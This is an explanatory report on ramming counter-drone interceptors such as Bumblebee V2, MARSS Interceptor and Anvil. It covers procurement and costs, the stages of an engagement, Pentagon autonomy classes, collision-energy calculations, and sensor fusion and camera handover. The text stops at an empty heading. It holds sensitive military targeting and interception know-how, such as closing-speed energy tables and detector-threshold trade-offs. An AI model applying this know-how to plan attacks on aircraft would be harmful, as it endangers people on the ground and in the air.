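# Ramming interceptor drones: how they work and where human control sits

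## What is a ramming interceptor drone, and why do armed forces want one?

A ramming interceptor drone is a small uncrewed aircraft that disables another drone by flying into it. The damage comes from the mass and speed of the two aircraft, and the interceptor carries no explosive charge or net. Sensors and software on the ground direct it towards a target, and its own camera and computer normally steer it for the last seconds of the flight. A person usually approves the attack at some point. Armed forces want these interceptors mainly because the drones that attack them are cheap and numerous, while most of the missiles that can shoot those drones down are expensive and in short supply.

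A current American example is the Bumblebee V2, a quadcopter (a drone with four rotors) from the Californian company Perennial Autonomy. The buyer is Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (JIATF 401), the Pentagon body that researches, tests and buys counter-drone equipment. Scher (2026), in *JIATF-401 acquires advanced kinetic counter-drone system to enhance warfighter lethality*, describes a collision that leaves both the interceptor and its target inoperable, so a successful attack uses up the interceptor.

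"Interceptor drone" is a broader term than "ramming interceptor drone". It covers any drone meant to stop other drones, whether by collision, explosive charge or net. Many of the interceptor drones in the news carry explosives. The Ukrainian Sting does, and Merops, which Perennial developed for Ukraine, can. Prices, kill counts and success rates for these models therefore don't apply to ramming, because an explosive charge can make up for a near miss, whereas a rammer has to hit its target. The two kinds are hard to tell apart on video, since many armed interceptors also fly straight into the target and explode on contact. The Army has been explicit about how the Bumblebee V2 works. In *Rangers assess Bumblebee V2 at Fort Benning for homeland defense*, Scher (2026) contrasts its "pure physical-collision mechanism" with weapons that use explosive payloads.

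### The alternatives

Jamming is attractive where it works because it needs no ammunition. A jammer drowns out the radio link between a drone and its pilot, or the satellite signals the drone navigates by. It has no effect on a drone that needs neither. Kelsey Atherton argued in the trade outlet C4ISRNET in 2019 that more autonomous drones would push militaries back towards physical means of stopping them. Militaries have since gained another reason to use physical means, because some drones are now controlled through a fibre-optic cable and have no radio link to jam.

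Among physical defences, nets foul a drone's propellers but have a short range. Guns have to hit a small moving object at close range, and rounds that miss can do damage where they land. A laser is cheap per shot, but it has to stay on one spot long enough to burn through, and fog, rain and dust weaken the beam. The US Army is buying lasers all the same, and in September 2026 it gave AeroVironment a $464.8 million contract. According to Lawrence (2026), in *Army awards AeroVironment nearly $500M contract for laser weapons*, the company called it the first production contract for directed-energy weapons in US history.

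Guided rockets are a middle option between guns and missiles. The Advanced Precision Kill Weapon System is a kit that adds laser guidance to an unguided rocket. The Pentagon has agreed to buy up to 25,000 a year from its maker, BAE Systems, for up to seven years if Congress provides the money, according to RTTNews' *Dept Of War, BAE Systems Sign Deal To Surge Production* (2026). The standard version needs someone to keep a laser on the target, and it carries a warhead into the air above whatever the crew is defending.

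An interceptor drone with an explosive charge has that second drawback too, and its crew must store and handle explosives. Avoiding these problems is the main argument for using ramming drones at home. The Army presents the Bumblebee V2 as a weapon for protecting bases and infrastructure inside the United States, and calls it "low-collateral". That description is reasonable in comparison with a warhead, but ramming can still cause damage on the ground because both broken aircraft fall and the target may be carrying explosives.

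Missiles have the longest range and can catch fast targets, but they are expensive and in short supply. Primary Ignition's *X-Bow Lands Low-Cost Interceptor Contract to Challenge SRM Duopoly* (2026) puts the US stock after the war with Iran at fewer than 1,000 interceptors for the Patriot air defence system and roughly 250 for THAAD, which defends against ballistic missiles. Defense Daily's *Pentagon and Lockheed Martin Enter Agreement to Accelerate JATM Production* cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the country had probably used between one-half and two-thirds of its missile interceptors since June 2025.

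### What fifty attackers cost

The usual cost comparison is with the Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone that flies to its target and explodes there. Russia launches Shaheds and its own versions of them at Ukraine, and US forces have faced them in the war with Iran. Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll said a Shahed costs $30,000 to $50,000 and a Merops interceptor about $15,000, according to Military Times' *Pentagon inks $500 million deal with Perennial Autonomy for counter-drone tech* (2026). According to Primary Ignition, a Patriot interceptor costs roughly $3.9 million, and the US Missile Defense Agency wants a missile that costs under $750,000.

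Fifty Shaheds would then cost the attacker between $1.5 million and $2.5 million. Crews often use more than one interceptor on a target because the first may miss, so the defender's cost needs two estimates, one for a single interceptor per target and one for several.

| Interceptor | Price each | One per attacker | Two per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merops drone | about $15,000 | $750,000 | $1.5 million |
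| Planned low-cost missile | under $750,000 | under $37.5 million | under $75 million |
| Patriot missile | about $3.9 million | $195 million | $390 million |

A defender who uses one Merops per Shahed spends less than the attacker. Two Merops cost $30,000, so the defender still spends less only if a Shahed costs more than that. Even if a Shahed costs $50,000, four Merops cost more. Merops drones remain cheaper than missiles even when a crew needs many of them. A crew could send more than 200 after one Shahed before spending the price of a Patriot missile.

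This sum is incomplete. The $15,000 is the price of a Merops, which is not purely a rammer, and the Army's announcements of the Bumblebee V2 give no unit price. Radars, launchers and crews also cost money. The target matters even more. The Bumblebee V2 hunts small drones, and a hobbyist's quadcopter costs far less than a Shahed, so a $15,000 interceptor would cost more than the quadcopter it destroyed. The calculation should also include the value of what the defender is protecting, because the interceptor may still be worth using if the quadcopter is about to drop a grenade on a parked aircraft.

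Cheap interceptors may matter more for the missiles they save than for the money they save. Russia launched more than 1,900 attack and decoy drones at Ukraine from 22 to 28 November 2026, about 273 a day, according to the Ukrainian General Staff's count in UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. Firing one Merops at each would cost about $4.1 million a day, while firing one Patriot at each would use up a stock of 1,000 in under four days. No air force would use its Patriots that way, because it has little else that can stop ballistic missiles. In an interview covered in UA.News' *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones* (2026), President Zelenskyy said in November that Ukraine was critically short of Patriot missiles and that people were dying as a result.

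### From demonstrations to contracts

Ramming began as a demonstration in 2015, when a French company programmed a standard commercial quadcopter to fly a collision course with a larger drone. Purpose-built airframes followed. In April 2019 a Russian team released a video of a rocket-shaped drone with rotors intercepting a quadcopter, but did not say how it tracked its target. The company AerialX then showed its DroneBullet, also a rocket-shaped quadcopter, which used a camera and onboard deep learning (software that learns to recognise things from examples) to follow the target and plot the impact. C4ISRNET reported that AerialX expected the body to survive the collision and land under its own power, so not all early ramming drones were meant for single use.

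Ukraine first tried interceptor drones in combat in 2025 and began using them on a mass scale in 2026, according to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026). Interceptor sorties rose by nearly 55% from February to March, and by May the interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones of various types. These totals include interceptors that carry explosives, so they show that a small drone can reach a Shahed but provide little evidence about ramming one. Russia responded with faster, jet-powered drones. It launched around 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and the gap between drones launched and drones shot down began to widen. In the last full week of November, jet-powered drones made up nearly 60% of the attack. UA.News relayed a BBC report in which Ukrainian crews said some Shaheds had become too fast for their interceptors.

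American purchases began with a $5.2 million agreement that JIATF 401 signed with Perennial on 30 January 2026 for the Bumblebee V2, with deliveries from March. US forces then used Merops against Shaheds in the war with Iran, and in May the task force gave Perennial a three-year contract worth up to $500 million. Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, called it the task force's first large contract for counter-drone systems. The money came from a $750 million appropriation, according to his office's *Chairman Wicker Commends Pentagon for Accelerating Counter Drone Production with New Contract*.

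The Department of War's *Joint Interagency Task Force 401 Awards $500 Million Counter-UAS Contract* lists three products under the contract: Merops, the Bumblebee and the Hornet, which is a strike drone, not an interceptor. The contract is an "indefinite delivery, indefinite quantity" one, which sets terms and a ceiling, here $500 million, and leaves the orders for later. *JIATF 401 evaluating production decision for air-to-air interceptor* (Roaten, 2026), published by the defence publisher Janes, reported that the task force had placed no orders through it as of 8 July. By then soldiers had evaluated the Bumblebee V2 for nine weeks. Army Rangers at Fort Benning, Georgia, were flying it at small drones in its first formal assessment, and the task force had not yet decided whether to move it to the next level of testing before production.

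The ramming drone is also a small part of what the Pentagon is buying. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon task force, Army announce billions in counter-drone tech awards*, reported that in late September the task force and the Army announced ten more counter-drone contracts with a joint ceiling of $4.15 billion, of which they had committed $50 million. Officials described a "layered defense" of sensors, jammers and weapons for different distances, altitudes and sizes of drone. A rammer is one part of that defense and depends on sensors in other parts to find its target.

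### The stages of an engagement

An engagement runs from the first sign of an aircraft to the collision, typically in this order:

1. Detect: a radar, camera, microphone or radio receiver picks up something in the air.
2. Track: software joins successive detections into a track, a running estimate of one object's position and speed.
3. Identify: a person or a system confirms what the track is. It could be a hostile drone, but also a friendly one, a bird or a light aircraft. The military term for this confirmation is positive identification.
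4. Authorise: a person decides that the crew may engage this particular target.
5. Launch: the interceptor takes off and flies towards the target's predicted position. The ground system tells it where to look, which engineers call cueing.
6. Acquire: the interceptor's own sensor finds the target and begins to follow it.
7. Steer: the onboard computer guides the interceptor through the last seconds, normally from camera images. This is terminal guidance.
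8. Hit or abort: the two aircraft collide, or the interceptor misses, or somebody calls off the attack while there is still time.

The order can vary, and a crew in a hurry might launch first and authorise while the interceptor is climbing. In the order above, authorisation comes before acquisition, so a person approves a track on a screen and the interceptor's camera must then find the same object in the sky.

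### Three classes of autonomy

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), classifies weapons by who selects the target. A drone may steer itself all the way to impact and still count as semi-autonomous if a human selected the target.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A weeding robot would work this way if its owner pointed at one thistle and the robot drove towards it, found it with its camera and pulled it up.

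An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets on its own while an operator watches and can stop it.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further human action, so its operator may learn only afterwards whether it chose the right target. The Pentagon's definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes supervised weapons because they also select their own targets.

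A weapon's class depends on its settings and orders as much as on its engineering, so the same weapon can fall into any of the three classes. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Its operators reportedly still make the final decision on each target, and so use it as a semi-autonomous weapon. The wording of the classes may change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directed the Pentagon to update the directive, as Senator Gallego (2026) noted in a letter to the defence secretary.

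The Army's published material does not make clear where the Bumblebee V2 belongs. The drone recognises targets automatically, then tracks and intercepts them "with operator oversight", in the words of Scher. That phrase could describe a soldier who picks out every target or one who only watches, ready to stop the drone. The Department of War states that soldiers keep the authority to decide on lethal force with all three Perennial products, but it does not specify whether they make that decision for each target.

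## How does one drone destroy another by hitting it?

A ramming interceptor only has to break a part its target needs to stay in the air, such as a rotor or a wing. The energy of the impact depends mainly on how fast the two aircraft approach each other, so an interceptor can hit the same attack drone with nearly twenty times as much energy from the front as from behind.

### The energy of the collision

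The energy available to break things is

E = ½μv²

Here v is the closing speed, the speed of one aircraft relative to the other at impact, and μ is the reduced mass, which equals m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂) for aircraft with masses m₁ and m₂.

The formula uses the reduced mass because the wreckage keeps some of the kinetic energy after the crash. Barton (2025), in *DSEI 2025*, gives a weight of 8 kg and a speed of about 80 m/s for the Interceptor MR, a ramming drone from the Monaco-based company MARSS. Suppose it hits a 2 kg quadcopter flying toward it at 20 m/s. The two aircraft have 26 kJ of kinetic energy before the collision. If they lock together, conservation of momentum means the wreckage moves at 60 m/s, with 18 kJ of kinetic energy. The other 8 kJ bends, cracks and heats the two airframes. The formula also gives 8 kJ, using a reduced mass of 1.6 kg and a closing speed of 100 m/s.

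The table repeats the sum for a 200 kg attack drone of the Shahed type at two speeds.

| Target | Approach | Closing speed | Energy available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg quadcopter at 20 m/s | head-on | 100 m/s | 8 kJ |
| 2 kg quadcopter at 20 m/s | from behind | 60 m/s | 2.9 kJ |
| 200 kg attack drone at 50 m/s | head-on | 130 m/s | 65 kJ |
| 200 kg attack drone at 50 m/s | from behind | 30 m/s | 3.5 kJ |
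| 200 kg attack drone at 67 m/s | head-on | 147 m/s | 83 kJ |
| 200 kg attack drone at 67 m/s | from behind | 13 m/s | 0.65 kJ |

Once the target is much heavier than the interceptor, its exact weight makes little difference to the impact energy, because the reduced mass can never exceed the mass of the lighter aircraft. The reduced mass is 7.7 kg for a 200 kg drone and would still be 7.6 kg if the drone had burned 50 kg of fuel. Closing speed matters far more because the energy depends on its square.

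The sources agree that the attack drone weighs about 200 kg but disagree on its speed, so the table has two speeds. *Shahed-131 and 136*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives the Shahed-136 a speed of 180 km/h, or 50 m/s. Reed's *Iran’s Shahed-136 One-Way Attack Drone* (2026) gives about 185 km/h, and *GERAN-2 (Shahed-136)* (2025), on the Ukrainian military intelligence page War & Sanctions, gives 150 to 180 km/h for the Russian version, the Geran-2. But CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes a jet-powered model with a top speed of 300 mph as twice as fast as the Geran-2, which puts the Geran-2's maximum at about 67 m/s. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) also gives Shahed-type drones speeds above 250 km/h, or 69 m/s. So 50 m/s is a fair cruising speed but probably too low for a Geran-2 at full speed.

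All these energies are upper limits because they assume that the aircraft meet squarely and stay together. If an interceptor clips a wingtip and flies on, most of the energy remains in the motion of the two aircraft.

### What breaks first

A quadcopter stays level and steers by changing the thrust of its four rotors, since it has no wings or rudder. Each rotor is a thin blade spinning fast at the end of an arm. According to *Fault Tolerant Control of Multirotor UAV for Piloted Outdoor Flights* (2020), a hovering quadrotor that has lost one motor can no longer control its tilt in the normal way. *Upset Recovery Control for Quadrotors Subjected to a Complete Rotor Failure* (2020) describes controllers that cope by giving up control of yaw, the direction in which the aircraft points, and letting it spin so that they can control the rest of its motion. A drone with such software might stay up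 after losing a rotor, but the spinning would make it a poor platform for a camera or a grenade.

An attack drone is a harder target because it is so much heavier. A collision from behind delivers 3.5 kJ, which would be only 17 joules per kilogram if spread evenly through a 200 kg drone, far too little to wreck the whole aircraft. But the impact is concentrated in one place, where the structure is light. CSIS describes the first Geran-2 as a fibreglass delta wing lined with carbon fibre and a honeycomb core, with a span of 8.2 feet (2.5 m). Its propeller is at the back, where a chasing interceptor hits. A broken propeller ends powered flight, and a missing control surface can roll the drone off course, but a hole in the skin might do neither.

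Airflow adds to the damage from a collision because a cracked wing still has to carry the load of flight. According to CSIS, the jet-powered Geran-3, which kept the old airframe, was too weak for the forces at its higher speed even when intact. Aerodynamic forces could also bring down a Geran-2 with a damaged wing, though only tests can establish how often that happens.

### Four kinds of body

The quadcopter is the simplest body for an interceptor. It can hover, move in any direction and land where it took off. But its motors must hold up its full weight throughout the flight, and its broad frame meets a lot of air resistance at speed. *Planar-Sector LOS Guidance for Interception of Agile Targets with Lifting-Wing Quadcopters* (2026) notes that most interception research uses quadcopters that perform no better than their targets.

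A bullet-shaped interceptor has rotors arranged around a slim body. It takes off upright, then tilts and flies nose first, which reduces air resistance. The slim body has less room for batteries and sensors, and with no wing, the rotors still carry all the weight.

A winged interceptor gets its lift from its wing, so it can fly further on the same battery. But it has to keep moving, must bank to turn, and needs a way to launch and land other than hovering. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* describes one built entirely from off-the-shelf components and tested in real flights against other fixed-wing drones.

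Hybrids, such as the MARSS Interceptor, take off like a quadcopter and then tip forward to fly on a wing. During the climb, the wing adds weight without providing lift, and it catches the wind. The flight software must also handle two very different kinds of flying.

Whatever its body type, the interceptor must be faster than its target. EDR Magazine's *Killing enemy drones with a kinetic energy UAS; MARSS unveils its Interceptor* puts the MARSS drone's speed at around twice that of the smaller classes of drone it is meant to hunt. The speed advantage over a Shahed is much smaller. If the Shahed is 1 km ahead and flying away at 50 m/s, an interceptor flying at 80 m/s catches it after 33 seconds and 2.7 km. If the Shahed flies at 67 m/s, the chase takes 77 seconds and 6.2 km.

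The MARSS drone might not have the range or battery life for that longer chase. EDR Magazine gives it a maximum engagement range of 5 km, while Barton's later figure is up to around 8 km. The drone's battery lasts "several minutes", according to *MARSS Planning Interceptor Aerial Ram Deliveries In 2024* (Osborne, 2024). The Geran-4, one of Russia's newer jet-powered drones, manoeuvres at 186 to 249 mph, or 83 to 111 m/s. An interceptor limited to 80 m/s cannot catch it from behind and has to be waiting in its path.

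Meeting a target head-on saves battery and delivers more energy, but it leaves less time to correct the aim. Speed also delays a second attempt, because a faster drone needs a wider turn to come back after a miss. EDR Magazine reports that the MARSS drone can manoeuvre at up to 4 g, four times the acceleration of gravity. At 80 m/s, its tightest turn would have a radius of about 160 metres.

### MARSS Interceptor and Anvil

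The MARSS drone has a 90 cm wingspan and a carbon-composite body. It strikes with its nose or with the front edges of its wings and fins, which are titanium. The first version, shown in 2022, had four ducted fans (propellers inside a ring), and the current one has four open propellers. EDR Magazine reported that the 2022 version attacks from below or head-on, guided at the end of the attack by an infrared camera in the nose. The camera needs a clear view forward, so it sits close to one of the surfaces that hit the target.

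Anvil, made by the American company Anduril, is a quadcopter that rams its target from below. According to Digital Trends, its rotors are at the bottom and its other vital parts sit as low as possible, so the top of the aircraft takes the impact. Noble's *Anvil Autonomous C-UAS Kinetic Defeat*, a reseller's page, describes the same layout and adds that the battery and motors suit short, fast flights.

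Anvil is lighter and slower than the MARSS drone. TWZ's *The U.S. Military Is Buying These Small Interceptor Drones* (2019) lists it at 10 to 16 pounds, with an impact speed of about 100 mph (45 m/s). Polygon Journal's *U.S. Steps Closer to Fielding Autonomous Drone Interceptor* cites a later company figure of about 11.6 pounds (5.3 kg). At 5.3 kg and 45 m/s, Anvil would have about 1.5 kJ available against a hovering 2 kg quadcopter. This is a fifth of the energy available to the MARSS drone in the head-on example, but it would still be a heavy blow to a plastic rotor.

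### Does the interceptor survive?

A collision exerts the same force on both aircraft, but the lighter one changes velocity more. When the MARSS drone hits the 2 kg quadcopter head-on and they stick together, the interceptor's velocity changes by 20 m/s and the quadcopter's by 80 m/s. In the same kind of collision with the 200 kg attack drone flying at 50 m/s, the interceptor's velocity changes by 125 m/s and the target's by 5 m/s. Reinforcement can help an interceptor survive hitting the quadcopter, but it is unlikely to help it survive hitting the attack drone.

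The makers' claims follow this pattern, though MARSS has become more cautious in what it claims. In 2022 the company told EDR Magazine that its drone would usually survive hitting a "Class 1" target and could bring down three of them, but that hitting a "Class 2" target would normally destroy it. In 2025, when MARSS had been testing the aircraft for two years, its head of development, Stephen Scott, told Barton that the drone had "[a] percentage chance of survivability" against targets under 20 kg and that one broken propeller was enough to require a parachute landing. Hitting a larger target would usually destroy the interceptor. The later account deserves more weight because it draws on more testing and is less flattering to the product.

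Anduril's co-founder Palmer Luckey wrote in 2019 that the company's interceptor "almost always survives and returns to base", but in the same message he advised customers to plan on using one interceptor per target. According to Scher, the US Army's Bumblebee V2 does not survive its collision. These are different drones, so the accounts can all be true, but a buyer would be wise to budget for losing the interceptor each time. EDR Magazine's report implies a price of $30,000 to $40,000 for the MARSS drone. That is $10,000 to about $13,000 per target if it does hit three, and the full price if it hits one.

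MARSS has also changed its description of what the drone can hit. In 2022 its chief executive, Johannes Pinl, told EDR Magazine that kinetic energy was "not a solution" for Class 3 drones. In 2025 MARSS advertised the same line of interceptors for targets "from FPVs to Shaheeds" (an FPV, or first-person-view drone, is a small drone whose pilot steers using video from its camera). Whether this is a reversal depends on what "Class 3" means, which EDR Magazine does not define. A 200 kg Shahed is in the third of the US military's size groups but the second of NATO's three classes.

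### Collision or explosive charge

Anduril unveiled Anvil-M, an explosive version of its interceptor, in October 2023. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril Announces Anvil-M Munition Variant Of Interceptor Platform* reports that the company wanted to deal more reliably with "higher-end, faster moving" drones in Group 2. The US sorts drones into Groups 1 to 5 by weight, altitude and speed (C4ISRNET, 2023). Group 1 goes up to 20 pounds (9 kg) and Group 2 up to 55 pounds (25 kg).

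The collision formula shows why speed is a problem for the plain Anvil. If Anvil still flies at 45 m/s and chases a 20 kg target flying at 40 m/s, about half the speed of the MARSS drone, it closes from behind at only 5 m/s. The collision then has about 50 joules available, the same energy as a 5 kg weight dropped from one metre. A hit from directly below, at a right angle to the target's path, would have about 7.6 kJ available. For that hit, Anvil must cross the target's path at exactly the right moment, and it is too slow to recover quickly from a miss.

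An explosive charge carries its own energy, so it doesn't depend on closing speed. A kilogram of TNT releases about 4.2 megajoules, more than sixty times the energy of the most energetic collision between the MARSS drone and a Shahed at 50 m/s. Much of the explosive's energy misses the target, but Anvil-M can destroy a drone just by detonating near it, according to Defense Daily.

Ramming can still work against Group 2 drones. Marine Corps Systems Command's *PM GBAD successfully demonstrates kinetic interceptor capability* (2026) reported that Anvil destroyed various Group 1 and Group 2 drones in a demonstration in Arizona in March, though it did not state how many attempts this took. For its largest targets, MARSS has considered a bigger interceptor that would fly close and disable the target's electronics with high-power microwaves instead of an explosive.

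### What falls to the ground

The Army calls the Bumblebee V2 "low-collateral" because it produces no warhead fragments, as Army Recognition explains. But a drone knocked out of the air can still injure people or damage property when it lands, so Scher goes too far in July's announcement by writing that commanders can use the Bumblebee "without risking lives or property on the ground".

Ignoring air resistance, a 2 kg wreck gains 80 joules in a fall of about four metres, and an 8 kg wreck gains as much in one metre. Air resistance limits the speed of a longer fall, but if it held both wrecks to 15 m/s, they would still land with 225 and 900 joules respectively. *Data-driven risk analysis of unmanned aircraft system operations* (2022) cites two studies that treat any impact on a person above 80 or 92 joules as fatal. Those thresholds are cautious planning assumptions, and another study it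 cites used a dummy head to grade injuries by severity. A person struck with 225 joules might survive, but the impact would not be safe.

Small pieces carry less energy but can be sharp. *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (2018) examined crash data for a 2.5 kg quadcopter and concluded that broken plastic, fibreglass spars and bits of landing gear could cause penetrating wounds.

The wreckage also keeps moving forward as it falls. After the head-on collision with the small quadcopter, the joined wreck is still moving at 60 m/s. From a height of 100 metres, it would take 4.5 seconds to fall and could travel up to 270 metres horizontally. Air resistance would shorten that distance, but clearing only the ground directly below the collision would not be enough.

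The target drone can carry a large warhead. According to Reed, the Shahed-136 has a warhead of 40 to 90 kg, and CSIS reports that some Russian versions carry almost 230 pounds (104 kg). Breaking a propeller does not disarm the warhead. The drone comes down somewhere other than its intended target, which is a clear gain if it falls in open fields but much less of one if it falls in a city.

How much harm the interceptor prevents therefore depends on what the target would have done. If an armed drone was about to hit a fuel depot, two falling wrecks are much less dangerous than the strike. But if the drone carried only a camera and would have flown home, the collision creates a new danger to people below. According to EDR Magazine, MARSS's control system tries to reduce this danger by bringing targets down over areas where debris will do the least harm. This requires such an area within the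 interceptor's range of a few kilometres, and enough warning for the interceptor to get there before the target.

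## How is a hostile drone found, recognised and passed to the interceptor?

Ground sensors find an aircraft, software merges their reports into a track and labels it, and the interceptor flies towards the track until its own camera picks out the target. For small drones, the handover to that camera is the hardest step. A quadcopter half a metre wide covers fewer than two pixels of a wide-angle image at 500 metres and about eight at 100 metres, which is one second before impact in a fast head-on approach. Sensors can't measure hostility, so the crew has to infer it from the drone's behaviour and location, any identification signal it sends, and what they know about their own flights.

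### What each sensor detects and misses

A radar sends out radio waves and times the echoes to find an object's distance. The shift in the echo's frequency shows how fast the object is approaching or receding. Radar works in the dark and can follow many objects at once, but a small drone's echo can look much like a bird's. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System Detection* (2019), a technical guide from the US aviation regulator, warns that radars have trouble with drones that hover or only climb and descend. Many radars separate targets from the background by their speed, and a hovering drone barely moves. *HORUS Final Paper* describes a radar at a NASA site that picked up birds and cars in early 2024, and calls the radar's built-in classification "severely unreliable".

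Radar range is limited too. Janes gives a range of 3 to 4 km for the radar in ReDrone, a counter-drone system. A Shahed flying at 50 m/s covers 4 km in 80 seconds.

Radio-frequency receivers pick up the link between a drone and its pilot. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Counter-UAS Operations*, they measure a signal's frequency, power and timing and compare these with a library of known drones. Several antennas together can locate both the drone and the pilot. But receivers cannot detect a drone that follows a stored route without transmitting, or one controlled through a fibre-optic cable. They therefore often miss the drones that best resist jamming and so most need a physical interceptor.

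When a drone does transmit, its signal can reveal the model. Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *A2A-UAV*, mounted a receiver on a drone and recorded 15 other drones, all made by the Chinese company DJI. The best of six neural networks identified the right drone 69% of the time. About a third of the errors were mix-ups between three units of the same model, which would not matter to a defender.

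Microphones can detect a drone that sends no radio signal, because its motors and propellers still make noise. *Emerging UAS and Counter-UAS Technologies* (Brooks, 2019), a slide deck from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, rates their range as low and notes that wind disturbs them. Microphones give a direction but no distance. *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation* (2026) tests detection in one-second windows at distances up to 200 metres, with the threshold set so that 1% or 5% of drone-free windows trigger an alarm. If one positive window were enough to raise an alarm, a 1% rate would mean 36 false alarms an hour from one microphone. A practical system would have to wait for several positive windows in a row, which would delay the alarm.

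Camera images are the easiest for people to interpret, and thermal cameras work at night. But a single camera doesn't measure distance, and a lens that shows a distant drone clearly covers little of the sky. The FAA therefore treats cameras and microphones as secondary sensors, which check what a radar or radio receiver has found. Some radars automatically turn a camera towards the target, a function called "slew to cue". A bird or an airliner crossing the picture can then draw the camera away from the drone.

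### Merging the reports into one track

Fusion software first has to decide which reports concern the same object. It predicts where each track should be by now and looks for new detections near that point. It then adjusts the track, giving more weight to the more precise measurement. Many trackers use some version of the Kalman filter, which in one dimension works like this:

new position = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), where K = P/(P + R)

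P is the variance (the square of the typical error) of the prediction, and R is the variance of the measurement.

If a radar's direction is off by 1 degree, its position for a drone 2 km away is off by about 35 metres to one side. If the software's prediction has a typical error of 20 metres and the radar reports the drone 30 metres to the right of the predicted position, K is 20²/(20² + 35²), or about 0.25, so the track moves about 7 metres to the right. If a camera with a long lens measured the same offset to within a metre, K would be almost 1 and the track would move nearly the full 30 metres. A radar and a camera work well together because the radar supplies the distance and the camera supplies the precise direction.

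This helps only if both sensors are measuring the same object. If the camera is tracking a bird 30 metres from the drone, the same calculation moves the track almost all the way to the bird. Software can also create two tracks for one drone, or swap two tracks when their objects pass close together. A swap is especially dangerous after a person has authorised an attack, because the approval stays with the track, which now follows a different object.

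The Pentagon's common software for this work is Lattice, made by Anduril. Scher reported in March that JIATF 401 had championed a $20 billion purchasing agreement to give the armed forces and other federal agencies one counter-drone command system (*Joint Interagency Task Force spearheads contract, unifies drone defenses*, 2026). The trade site Unmanned Airspace put the first order at $87 million.

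According to MilitaryLeak, Lattice combines sensor data, classifies targets and reconciles duplicate tracks, partly on computers inside Anduril's own products. It then cues the Anvil interceptor, which flies to the target by itself and sends back video so that an operator can make a positive identification. The version that won the Army's fire-control competition takes in radar, camera and radio tracks and "recommends or assigns" a weapon, according to Defense-Aerospace. Recommending a weapon leaves more control to a person than assigning one. None of these accounts gives an error rate for Lattice's tracks or classifications.

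### From the radar's cue to the interceptor's camera

The ground system can update its cue during the flight, but the cue only gets the interceptor into the right area. The radar's 35-metre error depends on the radar's distance from the target, so it doesn't shrink as the interceptor gets closer. The interceptor's own camera must eventually find the target.

Suppose the camera has a 60-degree field of view and an image 1,920 pixels wide. At a distance d, its view is 2d × tan 30° wide, or about 1.15d. The table gives the size in the image of a quadcopter half a metre wide and of a Shahed with a 2.5-metre wingspan seen from the front. The last column is calculated for a closing speed of 100 m/s between the two aircraft.

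| Distance | Width of view | Quadcopter | Shahed | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 577 m | 1.7 pixels | 8 pixels | 5 s |
| 150 m | 173 m | 5.5 pixels | 28 pixels | 1.5 s |
| 100 m | 115 m | 8 pixels | 42 pixels | 1 s |
| 50 m | 58 m | 17 pixels | 83 pixels | 0.5 s |

At 500 metres, a position error of 35 metres in any direction means the software must search a square about 233 pixels on each side. The quadcopter covers only one or two of those roughly 54,000 pixels. A Shahed at this distance looks as large as the quadcopter does at 100 metres, so the same camera has several more seconds to detect it.

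A longer lens makes the target larger in the image but narrows the area the camera can search. With a 10-degree field of view, the quadcopter spans 11 pixels at 500 metres, and the image covers a width of 87 metres. The 70-metre band in which the target may lie fits with less than 9 metres to spare on each side. A 1-degree error in the interceptor's heading would use up that margin. At 100 metres the image would cover only 17 metres, and a target the camera had not yet found could easily be outside it.

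GreyB's *The Engineering Behind Autonomous Hard Kill Drone Interceptors* summarises a patent from the company Nearthlab in which the interceptor uses a telephoto lens at long range and switches to a wide-angle lens as the target fills the frame. The interceptor approaches from below so that its camera sees the target against the sky instead of the ground. On the way, it compares the target's predicted path with radar data to check that it is still following the same object.

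In Nearthlab's design, the final, mainly camera-guided stage can begin when the recognition score passes a threshold or when the distance falls below a limit. An interceptor could therefore begin its final approach because it is close enough, even if its camera has a poor match. Requiring both conditions would prevent this, but the interceptor would abandon more genuine targets. The patent describes a design, so it can't show which choice works better in flight.

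### Boxes, scores and thresholds

An image detector is a neural network that engineers train on pictures in which people have marked the drones. For each new picture, it outputs rectangular boxes, each with a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% chance that the box contains a drone only if somebody has checked the scores against real outcomes. The interceptor's software ignores boxes that score below a chosen threshold.

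Suppose the detector gives a distant drone a score of 0.6, a bird 0.7 and the edge of a cloud 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 removes the cloud and keeps the drone and the bird. Raising it to 0.65 removes the drone as well and leaves only the bird. In general, a higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more missed drones, but no threshold can remove the bird and keep the drone when the bird scores higher.

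*What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) measures the two kinds of error separately. The false negative rate is the share of real drones that the detector misses, and the false discovery rate is the share of its detections that are wrong. Many papers instead report the complements of these rates, which are recall (the share of real drones found) and precision (the share of detections that are right).

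Another common figure is AP50, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds in one number from 0 to 1. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half the area the two boxes cover together. Because AP50 covers all thresholds, a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that the detector finds 70% of drones. An interceptor operates at one threshold, and its crew needs to know the two error rates there.

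Software often shrinks the image before the detector processes it. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) measures the size of each drone after reducing the image to 640 by 640 pixels, because the reduction can move a target into a smaller size class. Shrinking an image from 1,920 to 640 pixels wide would leave the quadcopter at 100 metres less than three pixels wide. With a good cue, the software can instead process only the area around the predicted position, at full resolution.

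### Results on small drones and birds

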